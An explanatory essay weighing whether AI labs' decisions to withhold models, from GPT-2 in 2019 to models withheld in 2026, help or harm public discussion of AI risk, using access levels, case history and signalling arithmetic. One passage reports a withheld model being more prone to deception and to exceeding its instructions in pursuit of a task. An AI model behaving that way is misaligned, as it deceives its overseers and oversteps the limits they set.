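# Whether withholding an AI model from public release helps or harms public discussion of AI risk

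## What a lab withholds, and what public discussion needs

AI companies usually sell access to their new models. Occasionally, a company announces that a model it has built could do serious harm and that it will not release it to the public. The two best-known cases are GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic declined to put on general sale in April 2026, largely because of its skill at breaking into software.

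People who follow AI risk disagree about whether a lab helps public debate by announcing that it is withholding a model. Critics say that a lab that withholds both the model and the facts about it gives people nothing to base a debate on. Others answer that people can learn something from the lab's restraint, and that a lab can publish what it has learned about a model without releasing it.

The dispute now reaches well beyond those two cases. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The sources also said that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models, the most capable ones, to the public.

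Withholding here means a lab's decision not to make a finished model available to the general public, either temporarily or permanently.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The levels differ in what people outside the lab can do with a model, and therefore in what they can find out.

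A fully closed model stays inside the lab, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Even when the lab announces it, as Google did with its image generator Imagen, outsiders see only the samples that the lab picked. Solaiman points out that if an announcement shows only animals and human silhouettes, nobody can tell from it how the system depicts people. Meanwhile, the lab may use the model for its own projects, a practice known as internal deployment.

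Under restricted access, the lab lets selected organisations or testers use the model, and the terms determine what they can examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. A tester with black-box access sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on material the tester chooses). White-box access lets the tester read and alter the model's internal states, which may reveal dangerous abilities that questioning alone would miss.

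Deeper access to a model makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. Someone who can only ask the question and read the replies has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). If they could also read the model's probabilities, and the answer was short, they could work out the rate from a handful of queries.

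Staged release means publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, with study in between. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months. Outsiders can examine a real model at each stage, but until the last stage they have to guess at the strongest version from the weaker ones. The method also fails if the model leaks early. Stability AI meant to run its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers for a while before publishing it, but according to Solaiman, the model leaked 12 days in. Journalists also speak of stages when a lab offers the same model to more and more users, which is restricted access followed by general release. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, used the word this way for GPT-6 Astra, which went to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying users.

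General release lets anyone who signs up or pays use a model through an app or an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. These customers can examine the product, but not the model in isolation. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as an interface with a hidden procedure behind it, which may include filters, several language models and further processing of the output. If the product declines to explain how to make a poison, the customer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, whether it was trained to refuse, or whether a separate filter blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues add that caps on the number of requests can prevent researchers from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

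Finally, a lab can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, calculate the probability of each possible output, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It distinguishes open weights from open source because the developers usually withhold the training code and data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that releasing weights cannot be undone. The lab cannot take back downloaded copies the way it can close a customer's account.

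This order, from secret to open, roughly tracks how many people can use a model, but not how closely anyone can examine it. A dozen evaluators with white-box access to a withheld model can learn things about it that ten million subscribers cannot learn about a released one, so a model can be withheld and still be closely examined.

### The model and the facts about it

A lab that decides whether to release a model also decides whether to release background information about how it built the model, what data it used, which tests it ran and with what results, and how its staff have used the model. Arguments about withholding often treat these two decisions as one. Solaiman distinguishes access to the model from the components that help outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, evaluation results) and from those that help someone build a copy (training code, configuration settings). Wasil,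 Siegmann and colleagues likewise argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that sharing is not "all or nothing", since a lab can choose what to share, with whom and when.

In practice, a lab can release or withhold a model regardless of whether it publishes information about it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but still published a system card, which is a lab's report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model it was not selling generally. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale with *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that its existing tests had missed and that came up during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and told the public about the failures while the model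 was still in limited use.

A lab can also sell a model without publishing a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) describes two earlier lapses: OpenAI had launched its deep research tool weeks before publishing the system card for it, and had once issued a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it shipped. The second case shows that a published report may not describe the released product.

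In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra along with a full system card, although the model's hacking ability met the company's own "Critical" threshold. Cases where a lab releases neither the model nor a system card are harder to name, because the public may not know the model exists.

A lab can also disclose some information about a model and withhold the rest. Anthropic published a lengthy system card when it began selling Claude Fable 5. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the company did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods. Most of these details matter more to a rival than to a citizen wondering whether the model is safe, but training data is an exception. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who know what a model was trained on can better guess which dangerous things it may have learned, and can design their tests accordingly.

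### Five tests of a contribution

Whether a lab has helped public discussion of AI risk depends on what one wants from a contribution. Five questions cover most of what people on either side seem to have in mind:

1. Attention: does it lead people to consider the question at all?
2. Evidence: does it give them a reason to believe one answer over another?
3. Checking: can people outside the lab find out whether that evidence is sound?
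4. Participation: does it widen the range of people who can take part?
5. Timing: does it come early enough to affect decisions?

These five tests measure only whether a lab contributes to public discussion. A lab might fail all five and still be right to keep quiet about a model, for example because the facts would mostly help attackers.

Attention is the easiest thing for public discussion to get. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, and the news spread the same evening. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Releasing a model can also draw attention to risk. Wasil and colleagues credit the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, with making people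 more aware of safety problems.

A statement is evidence of danger to the extent that a lab would be less likely to make it if the danger were not real. A test result with a described method is therefore stronger evidence than an alarmed adjective. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra fall in between. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), she also said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. So the public learned what kind of fault OpenAI had found, but not how often it occurred. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of scientists' comments for the press, Andrea Baronchelli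 of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision to halt the rollout but said that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Outside checks matter because a lab can underestimate or overestimate a model's dangers. Charnock and colleagues expect better outside evaluation (testing by people who do not work for the lab) to catch dangers the lab missed and to correct overestimates, which a public worried about hype should want just as much. Outside testers need enough time to do this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, got about a week. Testers also need information from the lab. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the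 company's internal results. Such an assurance helps, but the public must still rely on the company's word.

Open release looks strongest on the test of participation, but its advantage there is smaller than it looks. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can actually use. It calculates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors for a compressed version and about $300,000 worth at full precision, not counting servers. A university department might be able to afford that, but a local newspaper would not. Smaller models and rented machines cost much less.

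Most people who have a stake in AI policy will never test a model. A legislator or a hospital manager takes part in the discussion by reading, and needs usable facts more than a copy of the model. Who gets a say in the release decision also matters. Jackson credits OpenAI for its restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That objection would still apply to a lab that passed the other four tests.

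When people need information about a model depends on the decision they are making. A software company needs warning before attackers get the model so that it can patch its products. A lawmaker can use information that arrives months later, provided the bill is still under consideration. Information that arrives after release can still affect how people use a model, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release it, which nobody can reverse if the weights are open.

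### Four labs with the same model

Suppose four labs finish the same model in the same week. Each lab knows from its own tests that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software without expert help.

Lab A says nothing and uses the model internally, so it contributes nothing on any of the tests. The danger may also remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Lab A's secret may also get out. Mills's report exists because employees talked, and if Lab A's employees did the same, the contribution would come from them rather than from the lab.

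Lab B announces that it has built a model too dangerous to release and gives no further details. It gets the headlines first, since a press statement takes only an afternoon. But readers learn only what Lab B believes or wants them to believe. Giving up sales may make the claim somewhat more credible, but nobody can check it, so although anyone can join the discussion, they can only debate whether Lab B is honest. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra was fairly close to this, except that OpenAI did name the faults.

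Lab C also withholds the model, but it publishes its tests, with methods and results, and gives outside evaluators enough access and time to repeat them. It does best on evidence. It does well on checking, but it picks the evaluators and decides what to publish, so a reader who distrusts the lab has some reason to distrust those choices. It may also have to cut material, which leaves outsiders less to verify. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as weak points in a model's safeguards. The evaluation also makes Lab C slower than Lab B, by however many weeks it takes.

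Lab D puts the model on general release with no documentation. Anyone who can pay may try it, including people Lab C would never have thought to invite, such as a security researcher in Nairobi or a sceptic who thinks the danger is just marketing. Lab D supplies no evidence, but its users will soon produce some, and other users can repeat what they did. They cannot compare their results with the lab's own, and if Lab D offers the model only through an app, they cannot tell how much of what they see comes from filters. Publishing the weights would solve the problem with filters. Either way, attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else, and software companies learn of the danger no earlier than attackers do.

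| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | High | High | On the product at first, on the danger once users run into it |
| Evidence | None | The lab's word | Results and methods | None from the lab; users gather their own |
| Checking | None | None | In depth, by invited evaluators | By any user, without the lab's results |
| Participation | None | Anyone can comment, on very little | Anyone can read, few can test | Anyone who can pay or has the hardware |
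| Timing | No contribution | Earliest | Before release, some weeks after Lab B | After the model is in use |

No lab is best in every row. Lab C matches or beats Lab B on everything except speed, and Lab B could close most of the gap by publishing what it already knows. Lab C and Lab D are harder to compare. Lab D gives more people access, and they don't need the lab's permission to disagree with it, which matters a lot if one suspects that labs exaggerate. But if the danger is real, that wider access exposes everyone who runs the affected software.

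The two labs also differ in what they can do afterwards. Wasil and colleagues note that a lab can reverse a decision not to disclose, but not a disclosure. This applies to Lab C's published tests as well as Lab D's model, though publishing the tests was a smaller step. Once the software companies have patched their products, Lab C can release its model and gain most of Lab D's advantage in participation. Lab D can write the missing documentation later, but by then people will have been using the model for weeks, and if it published the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

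## The argument that withholding information cannot help the debate

Some critics would give Lab B, which announces a dangerous model and publishes nothing about it, no credit at all. In their view, people cannot usefully discuss a danger that they have no means of examining. Critics of Claude Mythos Preview renewed this argument in 2026, but it goes back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. It has four premises:

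1. Useful debate about a dangerous model needs evidence that outsiders can examine.
2. That evidence is the model itself or background information about it.
3. Only the lab has this evidence.
4. Withholding keeps it from everyone else.

One can conclude from these premises either that withholding cannot help the debate or, more weakly, that it helps less than disclosure would. A single case in which withholding helped would refute the stronger conclusion but not the weaker one.

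The weak conclusion can also rest on the less absolute premises that people argue better with more evidence and that withholding leaves them with less. But it assumes that people would have paid as much attention to the danger if the lab had published everything.

### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

GPT-2 is a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few opening lines, it continues in the same style. Its most famous sample was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February and announced that the company would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

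The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper with test results. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam.

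Concern about misuse was only part of OpenAI's reason for withholding the model. The fullest account of the decision is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and lab staff between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that withholding was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected language models to improve quickly, and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before it really mattered. They also hoped to frame the subject before others did. In January, Google researchers had listed generating realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar system.

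In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and said that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish and when. Its stated aim was therefore a debate about how labs should behave rather than about how dangerous GPT-2 was.

The launch of GPT-2 made it hard to distinguish a model known to be dangerous from one not known to be safe. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories all appeared on the same day. The Next Web described many reports about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had only been unsure the model was safe, and that their worry was about text generators in general. By then, the "too dangerous" label was already established. When the full model came out in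 November, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

In May, OpenAI recast its decision as a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

### The critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied within weeks. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how OpenAI did so. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a risk assessment, so readers could not tell how advanced or frightening the model was. Independent researchers could not study those risks or look for remedies, although powerful organisations could rebuild the model. A few journalists had access to the full version before the announcement. EFF also worried that withholding models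 could weaken the field's habit of openness, which gave companies a social reason to publish work they had commercial reasons to hide. It asked OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult outsiders before making such a decision again.

EFF objected most sharply to OpenAI calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for the company to write a patch, and then publishes. EFF pointed out that GPT-2 did not fit this procedure, because no vendor could patch the public's willingness to believe a fake news story and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Waiting makes it safer to publish a software flaw because the flaw will soon be fixed. EFF argued that the risk from GPT-2 would instead grow during the wait, as powerful institutions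 built their own copies while the people who needed to prepare learned little.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) uses the same comparison more sympathetically. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before anyone has had time to prepare for it. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was reluctant to make similarly sudden releases normal in AI. On this version of the analogy, a delay can be justified even without a vendor to fix the flaw, as long as it gives people notice.

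Howard also estimated how much notice they would get. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight processors a month to train. The new one was about ten times larger, so a rival might need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. That suggested a couple of months' notice. But Howard thought the likeliest abuser was a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000, while many of the people it might target could not. The technology would remain "abstract and mysterious" to them. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

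EFF was right about the strict analogy. Howard's looser analogy works only if someone uses the time gained by withholding the model, and in February OpenAI had not said who would. The comparison works much better for a model that finds flaws in software, because the software's makers can patch them.

The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for release in an open letter, *OpenAI*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so society has to restrict access to them. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop did much less harm than people feared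 because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its abilities as widely known as possible. He added that outsiders need the model to verify a lab's claims, because even if OpenAI was honest, other labs might not be.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried less about long fake articles than about thousands of short, varied comments that would make an opinion look popular. Knowing that such comments exist does not help a reader tell which ones are fake. The remedies he could think of, such as ending anonymity or trusting only people one knows, would each spoil something valuable about the internet. He expected someone to rebuild the model within months, but thought OpenAI's refusal to release it had already done some good because it made people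 argue about a real case while the stakes were still low.

The essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, and Zelikman would have given the model to some non-profit institutions under contract. Zhang's main argument also proves less than he wanted. People became wary of photographs because they knew about Photoshop, though most of them never used it. If awareness is what protects people, a lab can create a good deal of it through convincing demonstrations, without releasing the model.

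Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had rebuilt GPT-2, later raised a more practical objection. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He said models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for identifying the text they produce. Shevlane doubts such tools would help much, since websites would have to run everything through them and models might learn to write text that no detector can catch. Even so, researchers need text from a model to test how well a detector identifies that model's output.

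### What the delay produced

OpenAI gave four university groups access to its larger models. Researchers at Cornell studied whether people believe machine-written news, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the models' output, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect text the models had written.

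The most striking result came from Cornell, and OpenAI reported it in August. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a propagandist would work, so the figure reflects what a human and the model can do together and is of little use for judging the model's average output.

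The detection results were also discouraging. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate to be practical. Existing methods were in the low to mid-90s, and did worse on text from a model that someone had trained further. This difference has a large effect on the share of false alarms. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be wrong.

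While the partners worked, other groups were building models of their own. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2. The best-known efforts, most of which Shevlane traced through interviews, were these:

| 2019 | Who | Largest model | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Comparable in size to full GPT-2 | Training code, smaller models and detectors; the largest model only to researchers who asked, until September |
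| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | 1.5 billion parameters, but much weaker than GPT-2 | Not the model |
| August | NVIDIA, a chip maker | 8.3 billion parameters | Training code, not the model |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | 1.5 billion parameters | The full model |
| September | Salesforce, a software company | 1.6 billion parameters | The full model |

Money was less of an obstacle than Howard had expected. Google's cloud-computing team gave Leahy free use of its processors, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, used $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips. After Leahy attracted attention, the team asked the two students to release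 their model quietly.

Leahy changed his mind. In June he had announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone could talk him out of it. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him and described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. The call shook Leahy's confidence, but he still meant to publish.

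Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. He said it mattered more whether labs could take their time over a model without other people punishing them for it, because one day a model would be truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his copy. It turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, so withholding it did more to support the norm of letting labs take their time than to protect the public.

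Some companies also followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which was committed to open-source AI, said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk of fake news but followed its release schedule out of respect. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had also quietly held back models or parts of them over concerns about risk. He therefore calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

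Work on publication norms achieved less than the talk about them suggested. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests disagreed about whether company labs should check for malicious uses before publishing research, though one who had recently designed a major lab's review process left keen to look into adding such a check.

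The Partnership also drew up questions for researchers to consider before publishing. Salesforce worked through them before releasing its model, and its paper gave the impression that the process had brought in values from across society. Shevlane found that Salesforce had consulted the Partnership's staff but none of its member organisations. The staff had not recommended release, and when Shevlane asked to see the company's answers, Salesforce told him they were confidential.

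### Testing the premises

Premise 1, that useful debate needs evidence outsiders can examine, is true of only some questions. Whether GPT-2 could write convincing propaganda was a question of fact, and in February people had little evidence to settle it. Zhang at first judged the model's typical output from the wrong page of samples. After one of GPT-2's creators pointed this out, The Gradient printed a correction, conceding that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones than he had claimed. With the full model, Zhang could have generated as many samples as he liked.

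People can make progress on the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay publication even without a dangerous model, because they can imagine one. Leahy, for example, changed his mind because of an argument that contained no evidence about GPT-2 and came from a man who thought the model fairly harmless.

Premise 2 is too narrow because it limits the evidence to the model and background information about it. Much of what people needed to know was about propagandists and their audiences. One of OpenAI's policy staff told Shevlane that nobody in AI knew how to think about such a model helping to topple governments in East Africa, but that experts on disinformation did. OpenAI could not withhold what those experts knew. The premise holds for technical questions such as detection, where there was no substitute for the model's output.

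Premise 3 was false for GPT-2. Several groups soon had similar models, and by the end of August anyone could download one. A lab can withhold a model only until others replicate it, and how long that takes depends mostly on cost. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took more than 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Shevlane reports that other groups were much slower to copy it. The premise therefore becomes more plausible as models become more expensive.

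A copy is also imperfect evidence about the original. Leahy's copy had the same number of parameters as the full GPT-2, but anyone who had judged GPT-2 by it would have thought the fears absurd.

As for premise 4, OpenAI did not keep the evidence from everyone. The public had a paper and a small model from the first day, journalists had tried the full model, and four university groups later studied the larger versions. Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) credits OpenAI with showing what the model could do, describing what it was and was not releasing, and listing its worries.

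Most researchers still had no better access than anyone else. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights and with no way to change how it chose its words. His group decided this was useless for research and built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Withholding the model thus led others to publish much of the evidence it was supposed to keep back, though OpenAI deserves little credit for that.

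So it is wrong to conclude that withholding information cannot help the debate. While OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its partners produced findings that anyone could read, other companies reconsidered their releases, and at least one person changed his mind for good reasons.

The weak conclusion is much better supported. By sharing more, OpenAI would have given the debate more evidence and made claims easier to check. Its own staff felt the lack of research. In April 2019 a member of the policy team warned a colleague that they were nowhere near knowing enough to make good decisions about release. EFF had proposed full access for academics, which would have multiplied the number of people working on the problem. It would also have made leaks more likely, since OpenAI had no secure way to let hundreds of researchers examine the model. That is a safety argument for narrower access, but it does not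 show that narrower access was better for debate.

The weak conclusion is less certain when it comes to attention. A contributor to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the argument over GPT-2 the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019, and recalled that the decision not to publish the model had drawn even more notice than its performance. Howard had warned about language models for some time, and thought that people took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could do. A demonstration with a full release might have drawn just as much attention, but nobody can know, because OpenAI demonstrated the model and withheld it on the same day.

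### Risk or conduct?

Attention helps a debate about risk only if people then discuss the risk, and at first many discussed OpenAI instead. The Next Web complained that the story immediately became about the decision to withhold the model, and that AI researchers spent their time arguing about overheated press coverage when they could have been discussing fake text and how to detect it. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers saw the announcement as an attempt to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it.

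Shevlane explains why researchers were so quick to suspect hype. To justify withholding a model, a lab has to say that the model can do something new, and scientists treat that as a claim to credit. University researchers already felt that company labs got more than their share of credit, so when OpenAI said that its model was dangerous, they took it as boasting.

The need to point to something new also narrowed the discussion of risk. GPT-2 was clearly better than its rivals at writing, so people talked about fake text. Governments could also use language models to sift through what their citizens write, but models that were already public could do that about as well. Withholding GPT-2 would have made no difference to that danger, and OpenAI's announcement focused on fake text.

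Still, some of the argument about OpenAI's conduct was part of the debate about publication norms that the company had asked for. Those norms are rules about how labs behave, so nobody can discuss them without discussing labs. EFF contributed to that debate when it said that OpenAI should have consulted outsiders first. Guesses about whether the company wanted publicity or investment contributed much less, because nobody outside the company could check them.

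The discussion of risk improved over the year, mostly because of people who had a model to work with. By the summer, researchers were arguing about detection rates and how cheaply a student could copy GPT-2. Shevlane's interviews are good evidence of how researchers and lab staff saw this, but he did not set out to measure what newspaper readers learned. The Next Web inferred from the headlines that the public probably still believed the text generator was too dangerous to release.

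Crootof discusses the suspicion of bad faith as the "pretext problem", in which a lab can exaggerate a danger to excuse secrecy that suits it for other reasons. She proposes that labs be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can weigh the technology's commercial and security benefits against how credible the lab's concerns are. In February 2019 OpenAI gave its reasons and some hand-picked samples, but people who found the samples unconvincing had little besides their opinion of OpenAI to judge those reasons by.

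## What a decision not to release tells the public

Crootof's pretext problem arises because a lab can benefit from secrecy. Defenders of restraint reply that withholding a model usually costs a lab money, so a lab that declines to sell a model it has spent heavily on presumably takes some danger seriously. The decision also gives other labs a precedent to follow, as AI21 Labs did when it copied OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, and everyone else a real case to debate.

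In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and market pressure then spreads them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

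The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism, but he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false idea of how much recruits care about it. Such praise is weak evidence because the candidate gives up nothing by offering it, and a lab's bare claim that its model is dangerous is weak evidence for the same reason.

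### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and can't be held to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A driver who warns others that a bridge is out, for example, has no reason to lie. But a lab may gain from seeming to have built something powerful, which would give it a reason to call its model dangerous whether or not it is.

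A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere party would find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose that withholding a model for six months costs a lab $500 million in profit and earns it publicity worth $100 million. If the model is harmless, withholding it would lose the lab $400 million, so the lab releases it. If the model is dangerous, suppose the lab also expects a release to cost it $700 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Withholding the model then leaves the lab $300 million better off. Anyone who knew these figures could infer from a decision to withhold the model that the lab considered it dangerous.

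If the publicity were worth $600 million, the lab would withhold the model in either case, and people would learn nothing from its decision.

The lab in this example cares only about money, but in the first version its decision is good evidence of danger. People can therefore learn from a lab's restraint without believing the lab is virtuous.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, applies this idea to AI, mostly to help governments and companies avoid misreading each other. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds of cost, and the last column of the table below applies each to a lab that withholds a model.

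| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | Example from CSET | Possible form when a lab withholds a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It makes a public commitment and loses face if it breaks it | A public commitment to test AI models | The lab promises in advance not to release any model that fails a named test |
| Sunk costs | It accepts the price from the start | Large investments in testing facilities | The lab builds a secure site where outsiders can examine the model |
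| Installment costs | It pays in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | The lab loses sales every month |
| Reducible costs | It pays up front but can recover the money later, depending on what it does | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | The lab pays for safety work that later helps it sell the model |

Withholding a model costs the lab only what it would have earned from a release. The cost of training does not belong in this table, because the lab spent that money before it decided whether to release the model. If the lab already sells a slightly weaker model, the lost earnings may be small, because many customers will keep paying for the old one.

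### How much should people change their minds?

How strongly a decision to withhold suggests danger depends on how often labs withhold harmless models. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab's new model is dangerous. Suppose also that labs withhold 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and always announce it. Out of 100 models, 30 are dangerous, and labs withhold 24 of those. They also withhold 14 of the 70 harmless ones. So 24 of the 38 withheld models are dangerous, and this person should raise their estimate from 30 to about 63 per cent when they hear that the lab has withheld its model.

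Now suppose that labs enjoy the publicity so much that they withhold 60 per cent of harmless models. They still withhold 24 dangerous models, but now also 42 harmless ones. Only 24 of the 66 withheld models are dangerous, so the estimate should rise to just 36 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of danger after the announcement = odds before × (share of dangerous models withheld ÷ share of harmless models withheld)

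The odds start at 30 to 70. In the first case, the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so the odds become 120 to 70. In the second, it is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, so they become 40 to 70.

Marketing would make the announcement uninformative only if labs were as likely to withhold a harmless model as a dangerous one. The ratio would then be 1, and the estimate would stay at 30 per cent. If labs were more likely to withhold harmless models, the announcement would be reassuring. At any ratio above 1, people should still raise their estimate, though by less than they would without the marketing.

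Labs can also withhold harmless models for honest reasons. Their tests may give false alarms, or they may be unsure whether a model is dangerous, as OpenAI said it was about GPT-2. The labs most willing to withhold models therefore provide the weakest evidence of danger when they do, because they also hold back more harmless ones. Suppose the public initially estimates a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A very cautious lab might withhold 95 per cent of its dangerous models and, because it often cannot tell the difference, 60 per cent of its harmless ones. Its decision to withhold a model should raise the estimate to only about 40 per cent. A reckless lab might withhold 40 per cent of its dangerous models and 2 per cent of its harmless ones, so its decision should raise the estimate to about 90 per cent.

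When labs withhold harmless models for publicity, a release also becomes less reassuring. In the original example, labs release 62 models, of which 6, or about 10 per cent, are dangerous. If they withhold 28 more of the harmless models, they release 34, and the same 6 dangerous models make up about 18 per cent.

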